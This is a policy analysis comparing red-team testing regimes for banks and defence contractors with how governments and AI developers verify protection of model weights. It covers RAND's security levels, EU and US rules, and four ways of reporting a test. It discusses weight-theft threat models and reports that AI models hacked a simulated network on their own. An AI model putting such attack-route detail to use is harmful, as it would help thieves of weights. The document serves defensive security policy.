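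A pass-fail rule will also misjudge some firms by chance. Suppose a bank fails if the testers reach any flag, and the attempts are again independent. A good bank, where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, would fail a three-attempt test 27% of the time and a ten-attempt test 65% of the time. A poor bank, where each attempt has a 50% chance, would pass the three-attempt test 12.5% of the time. The ten-attempt test would fail almost every poor bank but also most good ones, so the rule gives every bank a reason to want fewer attempts.

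### Whether a verdict encourages cheating

The usual argument against verdicts is that firms will manipulate the test to pass, for instance by excluding weak systems.

But the Bank of England has to guard against manipulation in CBEST even though no firm can fail it, and some Japanese firms warned their defenders that voluntary tests were coming. Even without a verdict, managers may want to avoid expensive repairs or protect their reputation inside the firm. The question is therefore how much more manipulation a verdict would cause.

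How much a pass-fail verdict tempts a firm to hide or dispute findings probably depends on how close the firm is to the pass mark. Without a verdict, hiding one finding makes a report look slightly better. Under CMMC, a firm that scores 105 because of one five-point gap can gain a contract by persuading the assessor that the requirement doesn't apply, while a firm that scores 40 gains nothing from the same argument. Verdicts therefore tempt borderline firms most, especially over the few findings that decide their result. An outsider would also find it hardest to tell manipulation from honest disagreement in those cases.

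Narrowing the scope sometimes improves security. CMMC allows a firm to keep its most sensitive data in a separate, better-protected part of its network and have only that part assessed at Level 3. The firm then has fewer systems to protect, and the data is safer. An authority should object when a firm excludes a vulnerable system from the test but leaves the valuable data on it.

A pass-fail verdict could also give testers a reason to be lenient. In CBEST the tested firm chooses and pays the red team, so if the test had a verdict, a red-team company whose clients often failed might lose business. An authority that issued verdicts would therefore have a strong reason to choose the testers itself, or at least to assign them at random from an accredited list.

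CBEST has safeguards that would work just as well in a test with a verdict. The regulator has to approve every change to the list of people who know about the test, which makes it easier to trace a leak. The standard contract clauses entitle the regulator to copies of all the testers' drafts, so it can see whether a serious finding disappeared between the first draft and the last. The firm, in turn, has to tell CREST, the professional body, if it suspects that the testers have manipulated the results.

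No one knows how often firms cheat under either arrangement. The incentive argument is a good reason for an authority to take control of the scope and the choice of testers before it introduces a verdict, but a weaker reason never to introduce one.

The effect on learning may be harder to prevent. Defenders who expect a verdict have a motive to argue that an attack was unrealistic instead of discussing why they missed it. An authority could reduce this problem by deciding the verdict before the replay and promising that nothing said there would change it, though the defenders might still worry about their jobs.

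### The case for verdicts

The strongest evidence for verdicts is what happened before CMMC. Contractors had a legal duty to meet the requirements, but usually nobody outside the firm checked. Both the inspector general and the later government assessments found that many did not comply. The 110 requirements already told these firms what to fix, as a list of findings would have. The firms lacked a reason to act soon, and the prospect of losing contracts would have given them one.

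Banks are different because they have permanent supervisors who can pursue each repair, but the repairs then depend heavily on the supervisor. A supervisor who has worked with a bank for years may come to see its problems as the bank's managers do, which economists call regulatory capture. A busy supervisor may also accept one more reasonable-sounding excuse for a delay. Under CMMC, a firm's conditional status expires after 180 days however good its excuse is. This is sometimes unfair, such as when a firm misses the deadline because a supplier went bankrupt.

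Verdicts are also useful to people who can't see the findings. A purchasing officer at the Defense Department can look up whether a contractor has the required status without understanding any of its 110 scores. The invented bank's corporate customer wanted to know whether payments were safe, but it had only an attestation, which doesn't answer that question. A verdict would at least be an attempt at an answer. If an authority published verdicts, legislators and journalists could ask why a firm that had failed twice was still operating, which they can't do when both the findings and the supervisor's response are confidential.

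CMMC's recent history shows how hard it is to keep such a consequence in place. Its second phase would have required outside certification for many contracts from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended that phase and kept only the self-assessment requirement, according to the office of its chief information officer (DoD CIO, 2026). Under a companion memo, officials must remove the certification requirements from new invitations to bid, the law blog Byte Back (2026) reports.

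Cost was one of the main reasons. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a government estimate that outside certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. Assessors were also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) counted around 100 and quoted experts who thought the department needed thousands. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that waivers would not solve the underlying problem and, if frequent, could undermine the whole programme.

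The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticised the idea behind the scheme. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She objected to checks that capture only one moment and noted that CMMC doesn't cover production-line machinery. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's consultation supported the pause, though many came from firms that would have had to pay for certification. Assessors, who would have earned the fees, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that it still had to resolve this.

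Her predecessor, Arrington (2026), disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

A fixed rule can stop an official from going easy on one firm, but firms can still jointly press the government to change the rule. This at least happened in public, with a consultation, an audit report and a former official's objections. If a supervisor quietly gives a bank another six months to fix its passwords, probably nobody outside the two organisations will know.

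## How governments check AI developers' protection of model weights

Whether a developer protects its weights well enough depends on who is trying to steal them. Researchers have proposed a scale of attackers, and some developers now use it. Governments have done much less to find out which attackers on that scale each developer could stop.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation that often advises the government. The report divides attackers into five classes by staff, budget, time and existing access. A system's security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest class of attacker it could probably stop.

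| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Largest attack in that class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
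| SL5 | The most capable agencies, with this theft as a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker.

A developer that claims to meet SL3 is giving itself a pass-fail verdict. It claims that a criminal syndicate would probably fail to steal its weights, but makes no promise about a foreign intelligence service. A Common Criteria pass is limited in the same way.

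The claim "We meet SL3" is also ambiguous, because the report describes both the attackers at each level and the measures it recommends against them. The claim could mean that the developer has adopted the measures or that the attackers would fail. Suppose a developer adopts every recommended measure, but a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a laptop. The developer meets SL3 in the first sense but not the second, because an attacker could get the weights by stealing the laptop. In *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though she expects them to confine weights to data centres.

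### How anyone could verify a level

RAND published a scale but doesn't certify anyone against it. An assessor could check the measures it recommends, much as CMMC assessors check the measures CMMC requires. Testing the scale's claim about attackers is harder, and the formula for clean tests shows roughly how much harder.

Suppose "probably" means that the developer stops at least 80% of attacks by the named class of attacker. To make an attack success rate above 20% implausible by the usual 5% convention, the developer would have to withstand 14 independent attacks in a row, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. At RAND's budget limits, the 14 attacks would cost $14,000 for SL1, $140,000 for SL2, $14 million for SL3, $140 million for SL4 and $14 billion for SL5. Nobody could hire the SL5 attackers, because their skills are supposed to be years ahead of public knowledge.

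Even one full SL3 attack takes more labor than the smallest test the EU allows for banks. That test requires a manager and two testers for 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks, while the attack requires ten people for three months, or about 130 person-weeks. Leg-ups can make up some of the difference by saving the testers time.

An assessor of the higher levels would therefore have to rely partly on the system's design. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has two terabytes of weights. If the only connection out of the data centre carries one megabyte per second, copying all the weights takes about 23 days, regardless of the attacker's skill. An engineer can measure that limit without simulating an attack by a spy agency. But the assessor still has to establish that there is no other way out, and red teams are good at finding forgotten connections.

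Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the relevant attackers, which is close to what CBEST and TIBER-EU require of banks.

### Work on SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it. Nevo also points out that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the table's budgets will go out of date. Ten criminals with better tools might do what once took a hundred, and a developer could then lose its SL3 status even if its security hadn't changed.

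A group of security specialists is writing a technical standard for Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes separate working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, and a plan to produce a roadmap as well as the standard. The standard's first version focuses on decisions that developers must make years in advance, such as how to build a data centre and which hardware to buy. Repairing a badly designed building after a test reveals its flaws would be very expensive.

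RAND has also extended the scale to research know-how, which a thief could use to train a similar model without copying any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this know-how and proposes five levels of protection. Protection of know-how is much harder to test, because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A red team can prove that it reached a marked file, but it can't easily prove what a competitor would have learned from such a conversation. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so meeting one of its levels, like meeting SL3, is not an official certification.

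### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duty also applies to developers that don't sign.

A developer that signs the Code must define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text doesn't set a level, so two developers can both follow the Code while preparing for rather different attackers.

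The Code does call for attack tests. Its measures for checking security include frequent red teaming, and outside reviews if the developer lacks the expertise. The developer arranges all of this itself, without an equivalent of a bank's test manager, and the Code sets no minimum length for the attack.

The developer should send its report on its model, along with any available reports from outside security reviewers, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public may get only a summary. If someone steals the weights, the developer has five days to notify the AI Office.

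The Code sets no pass mark for a red-team test. If a bad result suggests that security is inadequate, the Commission can demand documents and corrections, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to evaluate models covers their abilities and risks, not the networks where developers store them.

### What US states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require a specific level of security or a test attack on the developer's defenses. A developer may remove details from the published version to protect its security, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with less to check.

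SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed to meet SL3 might therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the state's attorney general would need evidence that the claim was false, and the law doesn't provide for a test that would produce it.

The duty to report a theft is also narrow, because SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal group copies a model in March and first injures someone with it in September, the state may not learn of the theft for six months.

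New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also puts the new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how to follow up security findings, although the Act doesn't provide for threat-led tests.

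American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted laws on frontier AI. The Illinois law goes further, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as the main feature that sets it apart. The auditors come from outside the company, but they may still work from documents and interviews.

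### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three major bills on frontier AI under discussion in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would evaluate | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
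| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

The evaluations in this comparison test models. They could show that a model helps people break into computer systems, and so how much harm its theft might do, but not how easily someone could steal it.

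The clearest references to weights are in a June draft that preceded FRONTIER. It would have required developers' frameworks to cover the cybersecurity of non-public weights, Roll Call (2026) reported. A government-licensed independent verification organisation would have checked large developers twice a year. Breaches of the safety requirements could have cost up to $1 million a day.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* described that verification as "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The comparison is apt, but such a test doesn't measure how easily someone could steal a model's weights.

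The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, followed in July. According to a summary of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill defines any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt. Thefts that a developer could keep secret in California would therefore count as incidents under the bill. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive the incident reports and license the verifiers.

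Under the July version, the under secretary would have 180 days to write regulations setting the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and the rules for verifiers. Officials could require a simulated theft or accept a review of documents. That choice would affect weight security more than most of the bill's wording.

The June draft had developers hire their own verifiers, who could be lenient for fear of losing clients. To limit this problem, the July version required GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

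The SAFE AI bill avoids this by using government evaluators. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Evaluators who work inside a company would learn a lot about its systems, but its defenders would recognize them, so they would make a better control team than red team. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the emergency power would start almost immediately.

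MONITOR is the newest of the three. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Another House bill would have GAO audit the measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported. GAO's auditors don't work for the developers or for the department that regulates them, and GAO usually publishes its reports. It might therefore describe weaknesses common to several developers, as the Bank of England does for banks, but with so few developers, it would struggle to keep them anonymous.

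### What the White House has arranged

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

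The order is voluntary and explicitly doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. It calls for cybersecurity and protection against insiders when the government gets access to a model, but it doesn't order anyone to test the developer's own network, where the model is also stored. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required developers to report how they protected their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

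The NSA is probably better placed than any private company to imitate an SL4 or SL5 attacker. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA both set the standard for models and judge whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and government agencies keep the final decision. These centres would also be attractive for testing weight security, because they don't depend on developers' money.

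Outsiders can't examine the standard either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models and that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear.

In a separate accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the same date, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to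 review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish. The published commitments also do not mention weight security by name. A company could include it among its technical controls, and would then be writing the standard its own auditor applies.

The auditors may also lack a method. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework relied on methods that do not yet exist. That seems too pessimistic for attacks on ordinary office networks, since banks' red teams have had a usable method for over a decade. The criticism is fairer for the specialised hardware on which developers train and run their models, because far fewer testers have experience with it.

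### Government tests so far

The US government's main testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had made more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). Developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards so it can see what a model can do. Tom's Hardware describes CAISI's core function as evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also mainly evaluates models and their safeguards.

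Those evaluations can include cyberattacks, so they are easy to confuse with tests of the developer's security. An institute may have a model attack a simulated company network, whereas a test of weight security would target the developer's real network.

In 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two new vulnerabilities. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the flaws without giving the product a pass or fail, and OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. A bank would likewise repair the flaws found in a red-team test, although neither flaw in ChatGPT Agent was a route to the model's weights.

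There is no well-known example of a government red team trying to steal weights from a developer's own network. An intelligence agency could have done this secretly with the developer's consent, and both would have good reasons not to announce it, but a secret test can't reassure the public.

### What developers publish

Most of what developers publish about weight security consists of targets and assurances. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale of security levels (SLs) to recommend SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These are recommendations, so "SL3" in the document doesn't mean that an assessor has found Google's security to be at SL3.

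Anthropic uses its own scale with similar names. In May 2025 it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Anthropic described some of the measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and a rule that certain actions need a second person's approval.

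In the policy behind that standard, Anthropic also expected expert red teams to run independent tests and management to be told of the findings and repairs. This is quite similar in form to a CBEST test. The major difference is that CBEST findings also go to the bank's supervisor, while Anthropic's go to its own managers.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists regular independent security audits among its controls and calls for public summaries of findings and repairs. A detailed summary would be useful to other developers, who could check their own systems for the same weaknesses.

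xAI, now part of SpaceX, offered the barest assurance. In its August 2025 risk framework it said that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. That is roughly a claim to meet SL3. The framework did not support it with a red team's findings or an outside assessor's opinion, and a company could write the same sentence whether it had withstood ten simulated thefts or never tried one.

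Developers also hold general security certificates that business customers often ask for, such as those for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An outside assessor examines how the company manages security, but only within an agreed scope, which may cover just the service customers use. A customer who wants to know whether a thief could copy the weights should first ask whether the scope included the systems that store them, and then whether anyone has tested those systems by trying to copy the weights.

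## Choosing how to report a government test of weight security

Before a red team tries to steal a developer's weights, the government has to decide what form the result will take, because that affects which officials and legal powers it needs and who can read the report. It has four main options: findings that a supervisor discusses with the developer, findings plus a short list of results that force immediate action, a rating against a stated attacker, and a certificate the developer needs before training or releasing a model.

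*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a scheme works less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and enforcement. A red team helps only with checking compliance.

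### Findings with supervisory dialogue

This procedure is the same as the one for banks, except for the target. The main flag should be a marked file that the developer stores next to the weights with the same protection. The testers can then prove, without moving the real weights, that they could have stolen them.

The government needs a test manager for each test and a supervisor who follows the developer for years, understands its data centres and can order repairs. These officials and the developer see the findings, and everyone else gets an anonymised summary at most.

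*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund periodic red team exercises at frontier AI companies. The proposal is mainly about tampering, such as planting hidden behaviour in a model, but the same exercises could cover theft. The paper recommends working out the procedures and building trust with developers before expanding the programme.

This design is most likely to fail because repairs are delayed. A developer that is about to release a model always has a reason to postpone a repair, and a supervisor who relies on the developer's engineers for explanations will find it hard to object. Outsiders wouldn't notice the delay, since they don't know about the weakness or the deadline for repairing it.

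### Findings with triggers for immediate action

A government could use the same procedure but agree in advance on a few triggers, which are results that force immediate action. For example:

- the testers copy the marked file out of the developer's network;
- the testers gain the ability to alter the weights;
- the developer can't account for every copy of the weights;
- someone finds signs of a real intruder near the weights.

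Each trigger has an action and a deadline. For example, if the marked file leaves the network, the developer might have 24 hours to close the route or disconnect the storage, and the testers would retry the route a week later. All other findings go into an ordinary remediation plan.

US nuclear regulators do something similar. When their inspectors find a security problem, they make sure the plant's operator takes "compensatory measures", according to RadWaste Monitor. These can include more armed guards or extra cyber security.

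The government needs the power to give orders immediately, officials on call throughout the test, and testers available for the retest. The findings go to the same people as before, but a trigger should also go to a senior official outside the test team, so that one lenient supervisor can't ignore it.

A trigger is a small pass-fail rule, so it also gives the developer a reason to cheat. The developer's control team might delay a leg-up if it knew the testers' success would force the developer to disconnect its main storage. The government's test manager should therefore decide when the testers get a leg-up. Triggers can also be badly chosen. If every test sets one off, officials will start to treat triggers as routine.

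### A rating against a stated attacker

A rating, such as SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale, indicates the strongest class of attacker that would probably fail to steal the weights. The assessors judge each successful attack by what the attacker needed, as Common Criteria evaluators do.

They also have to study the system's design instead of relying on the red team's attack alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls red-teaming "more an evidence gathering activity than a validation/proof". It scored one developer 10% for proof that its containment measures were sufficient. That developer had promised "advanced security red teaming" but hadn't explained what result would count as enough.

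The government needs access to the developer's systems and the right to issue the rating, but it can let others decide how to act on it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that a security standard would let governments set conditions for purchases and exports. Companies could also use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Assessors need to know what foreign intelligence agencies can do, so the government's own agencies would have to supply many of them. The government could publish the rating and keep the findings private.

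A rating can make people too confident, especially if they forget which attackers it leaves out. It may also fail to distinguish between developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company met SL3 at the time. If that were still true, every developer would get SL2 or lower, so buyers would learn little from the ratings. The ratings would also let criminals know that bribing an employee might be enough to steal the weights.

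### A certificate before training or release

The strictest option is to bar a developer from training or releasing a model until an authority has certified its security. In the toughest scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, the developer registers its model, assesses itself and submits a security plan. The authority assigns the developer to a risk tier, then reviews the plan and inspects the site, and audits continue afterwards. The scheme includes independent government penetration tests, and the authority can fine a developer or suspend its operations.

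US nuclear regulation is a precedent for the approval step. A 2009 rule requires every US power reactor to have a cybersecurity plan that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved, according to the commission's inspector general (NRC OIG, 2026).

A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist. If a developer needs the certificate only before release, and not before training, it could hold the weights for months without one. For a model that finishes training in March and is released in September, that gap could be six months.

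The authority needs a law that lets it stop a training run, enough assessors to avoid long queues, and lawyers to handle appeals. The public sees whether a developer has a certificate.

This design can fail if the standard is set at the wrong level. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that current best practice doesn't reach SL5, so no developer could get a certificate at that level. At SL2, every developer might get one and still be easy for a foreign state to breach. The official guidance is also unfinished. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology released an initial draft on the security of AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

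Another problem is who signs the certificate. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief certify that its secure rooms meet the rules. Its chapter *Open questions* leaves unresolved whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A government could also be reluctant to refuse a certificate, since refusal might stop the country's leading developer while foreign rivals carry on.

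### How far the comparison with finance holds

Much of the procedure for banks would suit AI developers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government could afford a permanent supervisor for each. Developers' computers are in constant use, so the safeguards for testing live systems are relevant. Developers also face different attackers, and one may worry mostly about spies while another worries about its many contractors. Testers also need honest answers from the developer's engineers, who are likely the only people who know where all the copies of the weights are.

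The ECB designed TIBER-EU for other sectors as well as finance, and mentions telecommunications and utility companies as possible users. But it wants the tested organisations to be "sufficiently mature" in their use of technology. A developer that can't list every copy of its weights should make that list before testers spend three months attacking its systems.

The most serious objection to the comparison is that nobody can take back copied weights. A bank can often recover a fraudulent payment, and it can replace stolen passwords. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted copy at scale, and that the theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

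A defender of the bank model could reply that banks can't recall leaked customer records either. A better reply is that a fail verdict doesn't bring stolen weights back. Theft can't be undone, which is a reason to close the attacker's route quickly, and a finding with a deadline can do that as well as a verdict can, but only if someone can enforce the deadline.

Another objection is that the thief may be a state, which no hired red team can fully imitate. This is a bigger problem for ratings and certificates than for findings, because a way in that a weak red team finds is still real. But a developer that has fixed every finding may still wrongly think it is safe from states, so the testers should state in the report which attackers they couldn't imitate.

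The comparison is weakest on supervision. Banks had permanent supervisors long before anyone ran these tests. The EU's AI Office has some comparable powers over AI developers, but no US regulator has a similar role. The EU and the US would also both need staff who can tell whether a repair to a training cluster is adequate. Without such staff and powers, they could not ensure that developers fix the problems a test finds.

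The best reply is that governments can start testing before they have a full supervisor. But even the voluntary Dutch tests relied on an existing supervisor to receive the results, and voluntary tests in Japan didn't always lead to proper repairs. Financial tests are therefore a better guide to running the attack than to getting the repairs done.

### The cost of slow repair

Suppose that a thief has a probability p of stealing the weights in any month while a weakness stays open, and that the months are independent. The probability of a theft within n months is then:

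1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Time until the repair | If the risk is 1% a month | If the risk is 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% |
| 3 months | 3% | 14% |
| 6 months | 6% | 26% |
| 12 months | 11% | 46% |

A 12-month remediation plan would be normal for a bank, but an AI developer that left a route to its weights open for that long could face an almost even chance of having them stolen.

Nobody knows the monthly risk of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If five developers had each faced a 5% risk every month for two years, the chance of no theft would be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With a 1% risk, it would be about 30%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a constant risk of 5% but fits 1% reasonably well. However, some victims may have kept a theft secret or never noticed it. A developer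 with a known open route to its weights is also in more danger than a typical one.

The risk may grow while the developer works on the repair. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says that in November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a week later the agency was advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

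The EU's timetable for banks would be too slow for such a weakness. If the testers reached the weights in week 9 of a 12-week attack, the remediation plan might not be due for another 21 weeks. If the chance of theft were 5% a month, the chance of a theft before the plan was due would be about 22%.

TIBER-EU lets firms fix critical weaknesses during the test, and a government should require such a fix for any route to the weights. The repair might alert the defenders and make the rest of the test unrealistic, but leaving the route open for the last three weeks would carry a risk of about 3.5%, which is too high to justify the added realism.

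When the full repair takes longer, the developer needs an interim measure. Suppose one takes a month to set up and then lowers the monthly risk from 5% to 1%. The risk over the year falls from 46% to 15%, about the same as if the developer had finished the full repair in three months. If the measure were in place on the first day, the risk would be 11%.

One such measure is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. *Security architecture*, another chapter of the draft SL5 standard, describes a physical limit that would prevent theft even if other protections failed. A software limit is quicker to set up but easier for an intruder to remove.

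The developer has to send the weights to the data centres that serve its customers, and a limit that delays a thief by weeks would delay these transfers just as long. The developer would therefore need a separate, closely guarded route for them, and the testers should attack that route too.

### One test under four designs

In an invented example, a developer's newest model has two terabytes of weights. The test imitates an SL3 attacker, who can be a dishonest employee. After six weeks the testers are stuck in the office network. In week 7 they get a leg-up, the login of an ordinary researcher. In week 9 they use it to copy the marked file from the storage system to a computer outside the company.

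The defenders notice after two days, but the connection carries 100 megabytes per second, so a thief could have copied all the weights in under six hours.

| Design | The result | What the government does next |
|---|---|---|
| Findings with supervisory dialogue | Critical finding: the testers copied the marked file in week 9, after receiving a researcher's login in week 7. Causes: researchers can read storage that they don't need for their work, and nobody limits outgoing data. | The supervisor asks for a remediation plan and presses for early dates. The developer offers to restrict access within three months. |
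| Findings with triggers | The same finding, plus: the marked file left the network, so the developer must act within 24 hours. | An official orders the developer to withdraw the researchers' access and limit outgoing data by the next day. The testers retry the route a week later. |
| Rating | SL2. The developer doesn't meet SL3, because a dishonest researcher could have copied the weights. | The government informs the departments that buy from the developer. Those that require SL3 sign no new contracts until it passes a retest. |
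| Certificate | Refused: the developer hasn't shown that an SL3 attacker would fail. | The authority forbids the next large training run until the developer passes a second test. |

The developer will probably argue that the testers succeeded only because they were given a login. That doesn't excuse a failure to stop an SL3 attacker, because a dishonest employee would already have the login, as at the invented bank. The argument would be much stronger if the testers had been given an administrator's login.

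How much the argument over a leg-up matters depends on the design. In the supervisory dialogue, it may take up a few meetings. If a certificate is at stake, the developer has a strong reason to go to court, because frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and delaying a training run is expensive. The trigger avoids the dispute because it applies whenever the marked file leaves the network, with or without a leg-up. The developer can still argue about the leg-up after the route is closed.

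Refusing the certificate also doesn't protect the weights that the testers reached, because stopping the next training run doesn't make existing weights harder to steal. An authority that issues certificates therefore needs a separate power to order urgent repairs.

Similarly, when departments stop buying from the developer because of its rating, it has a strong reason to improve, but not to do so immediately. If the government publishes the rating before the developer has closed the route, criminals also learn which developer's staff to bribe.

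If the test reports only findings, the outcome depends on the supervisor. A good supervisor might get the researchers' access withdrawn in a day, but a weak one might let it take three months. If the risk of theft is 5% a month, that delay means a 14% chance of theft.

### How fast a result ages

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

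The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, so its network might have something in common with an AI developer's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, some of which made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protections but no staff watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than intended, though it didn't give them a login. Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no deliberately planted way in. The network was also smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer possible ways in but less to search.

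GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on the same network. A government that used it to test a similar network in the summer might have rated that network safe from AI attackers. By mid-November the rating would have been wrong, even if the network had not changed.

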